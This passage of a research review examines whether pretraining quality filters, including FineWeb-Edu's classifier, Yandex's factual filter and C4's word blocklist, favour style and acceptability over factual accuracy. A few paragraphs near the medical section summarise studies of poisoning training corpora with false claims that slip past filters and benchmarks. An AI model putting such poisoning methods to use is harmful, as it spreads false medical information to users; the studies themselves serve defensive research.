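The paper puts FineWeb-Edu's crossing rate at 6% in the body and about 7% in the abstract. The 6% figure is safer because the body lists results by classifier and gives the figure above 7% for one of NVIDIA's. Either rate is large for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of the text it processes. Adding 6% of all pages to those that already pass could increase the selection by more than half.

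Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas to see whether the effect was limited to certain subjects. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above roughly the median score of the originals.

Three of their examples show how uneven the effect is. A chatty review of chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low for inclusion. A lesson plan on binary code, which already read like teaching material, barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15.

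The rewriter made small changes to the content as well as the style. In the tea review, "yesterday" became "a single day", and the lesson plan gained a closing sentence that recommended it to teachers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that such errors make their figures approximate. They also tried only one target style. Rewriting tidies grammar, adds headings and removes clutter, so without a second set of pages rewritten in another style, such as tidy forum posts, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the encyclopedic tone. Tidiness and tone are both matters of register, however, so the uncertainty is about which features of register the classifier responds to.

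The classifier could be defended on the grounds that a clearer page is better for teaching and that the rubric asks for clarity. But when three master's students each graded 100 pages with the same rubric, their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the large model's grading, which the small classifier then copies. The researchers spread the 100 pages evenly over the range of model grades, but picked them from those with the biggest differences between the two versions, where style had mattered most. The figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for ordinary pages.

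The experiment tests the weak hypothesis directly, and rewriting changed the filter's decision for about one page in seventeen. Register is far from the only influence on scores, which also differ widely by subject, with science near the top. The average gain of 0.30 is small compared with the 1.3 points that separate the average page from the cut-off. Style therefore mostly affects the decision for pages that are already close to passing, though an occasional page, such as a tea review, gains enough to pass from well below the cut-off.

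### The missing mirror test

The reverse experiment would take pages that pass the filter, make their dates, names and causes false without changing the style, and count how many still pass. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a pretraining quality classifier, so the evidence shows that style affects the score but not how much false claims affect it.

The structure of the classifier allows a prediction. If *x*′ is the falsified version of page *x*, the score changes by:

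***w* · (*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*))**

Suppose a biology page swaps the two gases in photosynthesis, saying that plants take in oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. Its subject, vocabulary and tone match those of a correct page, so the two pages probably have similar embeddings and nearly equal scores. Unlike the word counts in GPT-3's filter, an embedding reflects word order, so the classifier could in principle respond to the swap. How much it does would have to be measured.

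The nearest published evidence comes from software that grades student essays. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) examined essays into which earlier researchers had inserted false statements, 100 for each essay question. The grading models gave positive credit to false statements such as the claim that the world is flat. The insertions also broke the flow of the essays, so a competent grader had two reasons to mark them down. Those models were older than today's classifiers and did a different job, so they are at best an analogy.

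An assertive tone can also sway human graders. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), paid annotators generally reported fewer factual errors in model-written text than the researchers did, and the gap widened when the text was more assertive. Replacing Llama 3 with human graders would not by itself make the scores depend on accuracy.

A weaker version of the mirror test could use existing pages instead of altered ones. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to count the incorrect factual claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps on a sample of web pages. A researcher could use such counts to check whether the educational grade falls as factual errors increase among pages of the same topic and format. Meng and colleagues instead used the counts to choose training data. The resulting model predicted text very slightly better than models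 trained on data chosen by features that are easier to compute, such as length and repetition. They used all three counts together, so the result gives little evidence about factual errors alone.

### Usefulness on exams as a rival explanation

Another account holds that these filters select for usefulness on exams, and that their preference for certain registers is a by-product. The best support for this account comes from Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford, who studied how filters that use a reference set work. They published their paper in 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

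Researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several reference sets at several levels of strictness. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, generally rose. If the filters worked by making the corpus more like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting text from that set. For most reference sets, they improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

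The likelihood-ratio score explains this, because it lets a page score well mainly by being unlike ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by the filter's scores. Stricter filtering improved models' predictions on the highest-scoring group and worsened them on the lowest-scoring group. In effect, the filter had discarded the part of its own reference set that resembled the rest of the web.

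In another experiment, the researchers enlarged a reference set until it was big enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on pages that a filter selected using the same set as its reference reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad text at scale.

These filters all used a reference set, as DCLM's does, so the findings apply to FineWeb-Edu only by analogy. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied FineWeb-Edu itself in *Organize the Web*. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, question-and-answer forums and academic writing, and worked out which mixture best prepared a model for two benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favoured a similar mixture. When they selected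 pages only to match the classifier's proportions of topics and formats, they kept up to 84% of the benchmark gain from the full filter. Most of the filter's benefit thus comes from the kinds of page it favours, and only the remainder could come from distinguishing better pages from worse ones of the same kind.

Benchmarks also guided the developers' choices. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, the wider set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. Hugging Face chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge tests and scores on other tests. NVIDIA divided its pages into 20 bands by classifier score, trained a model further on each band, and grouped the bands by the resulting test scores. DCLM found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data.

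Selecting filters by exam scores gives accuracy some protection in school subjects, because a model trained on false chemistry should score lower on chemistry questions. It gives no protection on topics the exams don't cover, such as a drug's rarer side effects or the history of one village. Even in school subjects the protection is indirect, because benchmarks influence which filter a developer adopts but don't test individual pages.

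The two accounts are compatible because they describe different decisions. Developers choose a filter because models trained on the pages it keeps do well on exams, but the filter selects those pages by topic, format and style. Rewriting the tea review raised its score by more than two points, though the new version wouldn't prepare a model any better for an exam. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the quality that such filters capture as closely related to similarity of style or domain.

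### True but unconventional claims

True claims that contradict accepted opinion often appear first on personal pages and forums. Nobody seems to have directly tested how filters treat these claims. A good test would collect claims that experts once rejected and now accept, find early pages containing them, and compare those pages' scores with those of conventional pages in the same register.

The available evidence concerns where such claims appear. Hugging Face measured how well models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on unfiltered FineWeb predicted text from various sources. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia and academic papers, while the FineWeb model did better on Reddit, 4chan and Twitter. This suggests that educational filtering removes much conversational text. However, Lucy and colleagues found that older filters favoured individuals' websites over organisations', so filtering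 does not always disadvantage personal pages. Neither study examined the claims on the pages.

The rubric gives more reason for concern, though only by inference. A page earns the third point by introducing concepts relevant to school curricula, and a new discovery is not yet in any curriculum. If the grader applies the rubric literally, a patient's careful account of an unrecorded side effect would score at most two points, however well it is written. Hugging Face also aimed the rubric at grade-school level to stop Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages such as paper abstracts, where new findings usually appear. The good fit to academic text suggests this penalty is mild in practice, at least for academic papers.

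DCLM's filter might score a claim on a forum higher, since its reference set includes forum posts. But those posts are popular explanations of things people already understand, and it is unclear whether an argument against a widely held opinion would resemble them.

Most claims that contradict settled knowledge are wrong, so removing them all might raise the share of true claims in a corpus. The few that are right would be hard to replace, because textbooks don't repeat them yet.

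### Rewriting as a production step

Developers also use models to rewrite web text. Su and colleagues did this for Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by models. They had noticed that low-scoring pages contained more noise and errors, while high-scoring pages were generally well written and formatted. They had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite the lowest tier in Wikipedia's style instead of discarding it, which reduced that tier from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. The model also rewrote the highest-scoring pages in the same style and as summaries, lists, and questions with answers.

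Rewriting can bring a correct but rambling forum post into the corpus as an encyclopedic paragraph. It can do the same for a false post, while removing the spelling mistakes and capital letters that might have made a reader doubt it. Rewriting can also hide what kind of evidence supports a statement. In the Warsaw example, "I" became "a user", and one person's opinion of a cup of tea came to read like a reference entry. If the rewriter treats true and false pages alike, the rescued text has the same share of true claims as the lowest tier, and nobody has measured that share.

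Whether a rewritten page keeps the original's facts depends on the rewriter. Su and colleagues say they did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the originals. When they replaced low-quality pages with rewritten ones, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that false information introduced by the rewriter may explain the losses on some tests.

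In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) measured fidelity directly by extracting the key points of 30,000 web pages and checking whether the rewritten versions supported, omitted or contradicted them. They compared their own rewriter with two others, including WRAP, the source of NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style prompt. They had trained theirs with rewards for a higher quality grade and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. It preserved 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than the rewriters that relied on prompts alone.

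The fidelity of rewritten text may also affect the models trained on it. The largest models that Yu and Xiong tested had 2.8 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained without rewritten text averaged 35.4 on 22 benchmarks. Adding WRAP's Wikipedia-style pages lowered the average to 34.0, while adding pages from Yu and Xiong's rewriters raised it to between 36.3 and 36.7. Their rewriters also differed from WRAP's in other ways, so fidelity may not be the only cause of the gap.

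A rewrite can be similar in meaning to the original without keeping all of its facts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 versions of language models. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but lost some of the numbers and capitalised terms, and the share lost varied with the model. Numbers and names are the easiest parts of a text to verify, so an abstract that loses its sample size makes the same general claim but gives readers less to check.

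A faithful rewrite of a false page is also false, so fidelity and truth need separate tests. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Adding rewritten pages to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one version of the test from 23.4% to 26.6%, and its score on a group of knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. The rewriter, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned about each page before rewriting it, may have corrected errors or added facts of its own. The model trained with the rewritten pages also had more distinct text to learn from, which could account for some of the gain even if those pages were no more accurate than the originals.

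## Yandex's audit of discarded factual pages, and other filters aimed at facts

In 2026, the Russian search company Yandex reported that more than 60% of the web pages most useful for answering its factual test questions were missing from its training corpus, partly because its filters had discarded them. Yandex started with the questions, found pages that answered them, and traced what had happened to each page, whereas most studies of filters start with pages and examine how a filter scores them. It then built a new filter to find factual pages. Other developers have made accuracy one criterion in a quality rubric. Researchers have also checked web pages against databases of facts, though mostly for purposes other than filtering a pretraining corpus.

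### Tracing the useful pages

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an open model trained on 17.5 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on Russian. A comparison of two earlier models on short factual questions led to the audit. The smaller model, which could search the web, did much better than the larger one, which could not. The smaller model had based its correct answers on pages it retrieved, so the information was online. Either the training corpus lacked those pages, or the larger model had failed to learn from them.

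To find out which, the developers retrieved useful pages for their benchmark questions. They added the pages to a training run and confirmed that factual scores rose. Then they looked for each page in the raw collection and in the final corpus. For the top five useful pages per question, the results were:

| What had happened to the page | Share of useful pages |
|---|---|
| Reached the final corpus | 35% |
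| Collected, then discarded | 24% |
| Never collected | 41% |

The developers used these pages only for diagnosis and kept them out of the list for the new corpus, because choosing training text to match a test would have inflated scores on that test.

The largest loss occurred before any filter had processed a page. Of the useful pages that Yandex had collected, the later steps kept 35 out of every 59, or about 59%. That is probably far higher than the rate for ordinary pages; Reflection's rules of thumb and quality classifier, for example, together kept only about 14% of the text on general English pages. Some of the useful pages that Yandex discarded may have been near-copies of pages that stayed in the corpus, in which case their facts survived, but the published figures don't separate the discarded pages by cause.

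### A new filter for factual pages

Yandex first processed many more web addresses, which doubled the size of its raw corpus. It then replaced its older filters, which were very small classifiers that ran on ordinary processors. A large language model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the developers trained two new classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

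The two classifiers had similar overall accuracy but ranked pages differently, especially pages the larger one scored above 0.8 out of 1. When the developers added these pages to the training corpus, they saw their most consistent benchmark gains. They concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text. Overall accuracy didn't show this because it averages over all pages, most of which are easy to classify. The mathematics team had a similar problem with a 180-million-parameter classifier. Most of the pages it selected were good, but it missed so many other good pages that the team dropped it.

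Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours. The developers therefore arranged their filters in a cascade. Early stages that need little compute remove only the clearest rejects, and the larger classifier runs on what remains, about 5% of the corpus. The cascade keeps about 95% of relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute, so a relevant page is roughly nineteen times as likely as an average page to get through the early stages. "Relevant" here presumably means judged relevant by the large labelling model, so the 95% measures agreement with that model.

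Keeping more pages did not always help. A broad classifier for science and engineering selected several trillion tokens, and training on them raised scores on engineering tests but lowered scores on others. The developers cut that collection to several hundred billion tokens.

### The gains and their several causes

To measure the effect of the new corpus, Yandex trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings.

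| Test | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| HardMultiQA, harder questions based on users' queries | 51.2% | 56.1% |
| WikiWebFacts, questions from online encyclopedias | 76.5% | 80.3% |
| Expert questions on medicine | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| Expert questions on law | 38.0% | 44.7% |

These gains can't be credited to the filter alone, because the new corpus also had the larger crawl, new legal and medical collections, and a lot of augmented text (pages that a model had rewritten or turned into questions and answers). The developers say that augmentation and better recall in collecting and filtering contributed most to the gains on factual questions, but they don't separate their effects.

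Augmentation could account for much of the improvement. In a small experiment, the developers kept the source pages fixed and compared repeating them with adding rewritten versions and questions. The additions raised the score on an encyclopedia quiz by 6.9 points, from 59.5%. In one rewrite, a riverboat guide tells tourists when Peter the Great founded Saint Petersburg, and another gives the same fact in the style of an old chronicle. This variety of styles distinguishes the method from the rewriting used for Nemotron-CC that put text into a Wikipedia-like style.

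### Useful pages and true pages

A page counts as useful in the audit if it helps a model answer a quiz question, even if the page also makes false claims. A cookery site that correctly explains that the jalapeño is named after the city of Xalapa would count, even if it then claimed that eating one a day prevents cancer. A patient's accurate account of a rare side effect would count only if somebody had written a question about it.

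The audit also covers only half of the keep-rate test, because Yandex measured how many useful pages survived but not how many false pages did. A more permissive filter could let in more of both.

The test questions also limit what the audit can detect. Examples from WikiWebFacts include how many grammatical genders Latin has and which object the eldest brother receives in a Harry Potter story. Annotators checked that every answer was unambiguous, and the developers left out facts that change over time. Part of the test comes from encyclopedia articles that often appear in search results. Such a test can hardly detect the loss of a true claim that most people reject or that no encyclopedia contains. The choice of pages has a similar bias, because a search engine had to find them first.

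The published results also don't show why the filters discarded the 24%. The pages may have contained swearing, had a messy layout, been written in an unusual style, or been plain lists of facts that a classifier mistook for spam. The audit gives direct evidence that filters discard pages containing true and useful information, but it doesn't show that they do so because of how the pages are written, which is also part of the weak hypothesis. The developers could test this by comparing the register and toxicity scores of the discarded pages with those of the pages the filters kept.

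### Gaperon's accuracy criterion

Yandex's classifiers looked for factual content, whether or not it was correct. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a pretraining filter whose written criteria do include accuracy. They built it at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, for a family of French and English models. They had Llama 3.1 grade 500,000 web pages as low, medium or high quality on six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar and language, depth of information, and overall usefulness. The prompt told the model to assess accuracy by considering whether the content was factually correct, whether any sources it mentioned were credible, and whether it was free of misinformation.

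The model gave each page a single grade covering all six criteria, and the prompt gave no weights for them. Clarity, coherence and grammar concern how a page is written. A fluent, detailed page could therefore receive a medium or high grade even if its central claim was false, and an accurate page full of spelling mistakes could receive a low one.

*CuraWeb* combines criteria more strictly. Its model filter scores each document separately for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any document that falls below the threshold on even one. This step cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The filter does not score accuracy, though under this rule an accuracy score could remove a false page however well it was written.

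A model that grades a page without looking anything up has few ways to judge accuracy. It can compare the page with facts learned in training, which works for the year of the Moon landing but much less well for the year a village school closed. It can detect contradictions, such as a person who dies before being born. It can check whether the page names its sources, but it can't open them, so it can't easily distinguish an invented citation from a real one. When these checks are inconclusive, the most obvious remaining clue is tone, but a measured tone is easy to imitate.

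Grading accuracy from memory also risks favouring conventional claims. A model's memory comes mostly from its training text, so it will tend to classify a claim as misinformation if most of that text contradicts it. In the early 1980s, a grader trained on the medical writing of the time would probably have marked down the paper that blamed stomach ulcers on a bacterium.

A much smaller model, trained to copy Llama 3.1's grades, filtered the web pages using at most 512 tokens of each. It rated 2,630 of 10,000 test pages as high quality. Llama 3.1 had graded 1,930 of these high, 623 medium and 77 low. The classifier's F1 score was 75%, but this measures agreement with Llama 3.1's overall grade and does not measure factual accuracy separately. Nobody appears to have compared the grades with fact-checked pages.

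Godey and colleagues say they aimed to select text of high linguistic quality and meaningfulness, which suggests that accuracy was a minor part of their aim. They evaluated the filtered text by training small models on it and testing them on science questions and common-sense reasoning. They also found that quality filters tend to score leaked benchmark questions very highly. Filtering can therefore raise a model's test results because the corpus contains more of the test, even if its pages are no more accurate.

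### Well-written medical claims in filtered corpora

False health pages are a good test of what filters leave behind, since many are soberly written and can be compared with a relatively clear body of accepted medical evidence. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three open corpora for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they looked for two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to classify up to 100 of the matching documents per claim as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The table gives the percentage of documents supporting the claim among those that took a side.

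| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride increases cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | – | 35% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

C4 has no ivermectin figure because the dataset predates the pandemic. In Dolma, Jia and colleagues estimate that about 46,000 documents support the claimed link between vaccines and autism. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and a model classified the documents, but they are high enough to show that ordinary filtering leaves many such pages in place.

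The supporting documents in Dolma came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. A shop that sells magnetic bracelets has good reason to write politely and clearly. The microchip claim is stranger and better known, and most pages that took a side on it refuted it, whereas few people seem to bother refuting magnet therapy.

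The balance of pages also appeared to affect models' answers. Jia and colleagues found that a model's support for a false claim tracked the share of supporting documents more closely than their number. None of the three models trained on these corpora denied the claims about fluoride or magnets, which had the highest supporting shares. The researchers note that conventional filters remove profanity and hate speech, but methods for finding subtle false medical claims have been little studied.

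These figures describe filtered corpora. Without the same counts for the unfiltered web, we can't tell whether the filters raised or lowered the share of pages supporting each claim. C4, which used a word blocklist, has the highest share of supporting pages for several claims, but its sources also differ from those of the other two corpora.

A more controlled approach is to add known text and see whether the filters keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that 5.5% of pages with planted claims survived Olmo 3's filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary reader comments. The difference was not significant.

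In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a very small part of an existing training corpus with false medical text to study its effects. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview that covers the experiment, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Developers choose filters largely by benchmark scores, so they could adopt one that admits false medical text without noticing.

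### Checking claims against a knowledge base

Another way to judge a page is to extract its claims and compare them with facts from elsewhere. The largest published attempt predates large language models. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google scored websites by the correctness of the facts they stated, to judge sources for uses such as web search.

Sixteen programs read more than 2 billion web pages and extracted 2.8 billion simple statements, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The method then estimated two unknowns together: which statements were true and how accurate each site was. It assumes that a question has one right answer and *n* possible wrong ones. A site with accuracy *A* gives the right answer with probability *A* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*. If the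 sites are independent, each one multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by a weight:

**weight of a site = *n* × *A* ÷ (1 − *A*)**

With ten possible wrong answers, a site that is 80% accurate has a weight of 40, and one that is 30% accurate has a weight of about 4.3. Suppose two of the 80% sites list an actress's birthplace as Wales and three of the 30% sites list it as New Zealand. Multiplying the weights for each answer gives 1,600 for Wales and about 79 for New Zealand, so Wales has a probability of about 95%, even though more sites list New Zealand. The method then sets each site's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

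The result depends on the starting values. If all five sites begin at 80%, New Zealand leads by 40 to 1 because one more site supports it. The sites' answers to other questions may correct this later, but if most of the web repeats the same errors, the method will count the few correct sites as inaccurate. Dong and colleagues could reduce the problem by taking the starting values from Freebase, a large database of facts. Their method also doesn't detect sites that copy from one another, so a copied error can look like independent confirmation.

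They also had to distinguish false statements on a page from mistakes by the programs that read it, which were far more common. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't give it. Five imperfect programs extract "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times from these pages. The full method estimates the reliability of each program as well as each site, so it can attribute many of the "Kenya" results to extraction errors.

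The resulting trust scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. In a sample of 100 sites with high trust scores, manual checks confirmed 85 as trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Forums often had low trust scores too. A filter based on these scores would therefore rank some sites very differently from one based on popularity, and could keep an obscure, plain-looking site with accurate data.

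Coverage is the main obstacle to using this method on a pretraining corpus. Dong and colleagues could score about 119 million pages, fewer than 6% of those they processed, because most pages yielded fewer than five statements. They could use Freebase to determine the truth of only 26% of the extracted statements. Newer language models can extract more complicated claims, but the method still needs a way to determine whether each claim is true. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz call pretraining data "to some degree, unverifiable" because there is so much of it.

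Checks of this kind are more practical in narrow fields. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes systems that compare medical claims with research papers in PubMed and guidelines from US health authorities. Alber and colleagues built one that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. They applied it to answers, not to training pages. In a corpus where harmful passages were rarer than in their test, a larger share of the flagged text would be harmless. Yandex checked part of its legal corpus by excluding laws no longer in force and removing incorrect references from text its models had generated. Lawmakers publish which laws are in force, but few other subjects have such a definitive list.

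A database also inherits the errors and gaps of its sources. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) warns that automatically built databases are only as good as the sources they draw on. Gaps may matter more than errors, because a filter needs a rule for claims that the database neither confirms nor contradicts. Removing pages with such claims will lose the patient's report of a new side effect along with many false reports, while keeping them will let most of the web pass unchecked.

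## The C4 word blocklist and what it deleted

For its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), Google deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of offensive words. In 2021, researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by subject and found that less than a third fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. The rule deletes a page with a listed word whether or not the page's claims are true. This is clear from the rule itself, whereas a classifier's treatment of true and false claims has to be measured.

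### A list made for search suggestions

Google introduced C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), its paper on the T5 language model. To build the dataset, Google cleaned the April 2019 Common Crawl archive with a handful of rules. If a line contained the word "Javascript", Google removed only that line, but if a page contained a word from the blocklist, it removed the entire page. The paper groups offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help with its benchmark tasks, such as question answering, summarisation and translation. It doesn't mention accuracy as a reason for removing this content.

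The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that Shutterstock used it to filter search autocompletions and recommendations. The company's test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it acknowledged that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures. Wrongly including a word does little harm in autocompletion, because users can still type it themselves, but in C4 it removes whole pages that contain the word.

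A rule about single words also ignores how a writer uses them. If a slur is on the list, the filter deletes a page that uses it to insult a neighbour, but also a judge's ruling that quotes it, a linguist's history of the word, and a news report that a senator said it. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) notes that word blocklists wrongly flag harmless pages that use listed words in academic, rhetorical or expository contexts, and miss harmful pages that avoid them. For example, a politely written page that denies a massacre would pass.

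### The penalty for long pages

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each word on a page has the same small chance *q* of being on the list, independently of the others. Then:

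**chance of keeping a page of *n* words = (1 − *q*)ⁿ**

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, a page of 400 words has a 96% chance of surviving, and one of 5,000 words has a 61% chance. Listed words cluster in certain subjects, so real pages won't match these figures exactly, but longer pages are still more likely to be deleted. GPT-3's quality filter, by contrast, tended to favour longer pages. Long pages include court judgments, official inquiries and research papers, but also erotic fiction, and Dodge and colleagues don't break down page length by subject.

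This effect can be strong for academic papers. In *What's in My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues searched ten corpora for possibly offensive terms, using a different list from C4's. The highest rate was in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, where 17.0% of documents contained at least one term. A rule that deleted any document containing a term on this list would delete all of those papers. The rate was 13.8% in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Yet the terms' share of the text was less than a third as large in the papers as in the web pages. The median paper is about seven times as long as the median web page, so it has many more chances to contain a term.

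The same study found such terms on only 0.01% of C4's pages, so the blocklist worked as designed. A toxicity classifier still flagged at least one sentence on 5.75% of pages. Some of these flags must be mistakes, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that the others reflect offensive text too subtle for a word list to catch.

### What the deleted pages contained

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed. They represented each page by its words, giving more weight to words that were rare in other pages, and used a program to group similar pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, health, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

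The remaining 69% were not all harmless, since some clusters corresponded to hate speech. A cluster on a harmless subject may also contain unwanted pages, such as advertisements for pills in a cluster about health. Still, the figures show that sexual content explains a minority of the deletions. Dodge and colleagues add that the excluded subjects are hard to predict from the blocklist.

They also read 50 of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged that 22% and 36% of them, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the pages contained the kind of material that Google wanted to remove. But several of the others discussed same-sex relationships, and some were legislative debates about same-sex marriage. Those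 debates record who proposed a law and what it would do, and a model can't learn these facts from pages that were removed from its training data.

The blocklist also removed pages in some dialects much more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most likely of four categories, using a model that earlier researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data.

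| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

This matters for truth when people with direct knowledge write in their own dialect, such as tenants describing a landlord's conduct or bystanders describing an arrest. African American English accounts for only 0.07% of C4, which implies that somewhat under 200,000 of the 30 million deleted pages were in that dialect. Some of the gap may also come from the dialect model. If a listed word is common in tweets by Black users, a page that contains it is more likely to be classified as African American English and is certain to be deleted.

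### Loss by wording and loss by content

Suppose a clinic publishes a page about preventing HIV. The word "sex" is on the list. The table gives four versions of one sentence on the page, and the rest of the page contains no listed word.

| Sentence | Claim | C4's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condoms greatly reduce the risk of catching HIV during sex. | True | Deletes the page |
| Condoms greatly reduce the risk of catching HIV from a partner. | True | Keeps the page |
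| Condoms do nothing to stop people catching HIV during sex. | False | Deletes the page |
| Condoms do nothing to stop people catching HIV from a partner. | False | Keeps the page |

The outcome depends only on the wording. A filter removes a true claim for its wording if it would have kept the same claim in other words, and for its content if it would have removed the claim however it was phrased. The clinic's first sentence is removed for its wording. The weak form of the hypothesis that filters select for acceptability over truth is that they remove some true claims for their wording, and no experiment is needed to show that a blocklist does this.

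The filter deletes the whole page, not only the offending sentence. If the clinic's page also explains how soon after exposure a patient must start medication, the filter deletes that advice too, although it contains no listed word.

For comparison, a developer can build a blocklist to remove a subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list of terms, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", that its developers chose in order to remove discussion of AI systems turning against people. They required the list to catch all 230 examples of such discussion in a hand-labelled set while removing less than 10% of the training data, and they would have extended it if it had missed a page that discussed the subject in other words. They meant to remove pages for their content, but the list also removed technical documents and articles about science, software, ecology and government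 because those pages shared terms with the targeted subject.

The two kinds of loss occur together when a listed word is the ordinary name for a subject. A judge can hardly write a ruling on sex discrimination without the word "sex". Other wordings are possible in principle, but nobody uses them, so blocking the word effectively blocks the subject. The same applies when a patient writes on a forum, "I lost all interest in sex a week after starting these tablets." The sentence is polite, and it may be one of the few reports of that side effect.

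A model trained on C4 can still learn that condoms protect against HIV, because other pages explain it without using words on the blocklist. But if the blocklist removed a patient's report, the information in it may not appear anywhere else in the dataset.

The blocklist can affect a model's vocabulary as well as its knowledge. Google derived T5's vocabulary of word fragments from C4 after the blocklist had removed the listed words. Dodge and colleagues note that T5 therefore splits "sex" into two fragments, "s" and "ex".

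### The unknown effect on the truth share

Dodge and colleagues did not check whether any deleted page was accurate, and nobody else appears to have done so. Their study therefore shows that the filter removed informative text, but it can't establish whether the proportion of accurate text in C4 rose or fell.

The page counts limit how much the blocklist could have changed the share of true pages in C4. Suppose that 80% of the remaining pages are true. The blocklist would have lowered the share from 81.5% if all 30 million deleted pages were true, or raised it from 74% if all of them were false. The actual effect lies between these extremes and is probably smaller than either, because many pornographic pages make no claims worth checking. The possible change is larger when measured by tokens instead of pages, since the blocklist removed a fifth of the tokens.

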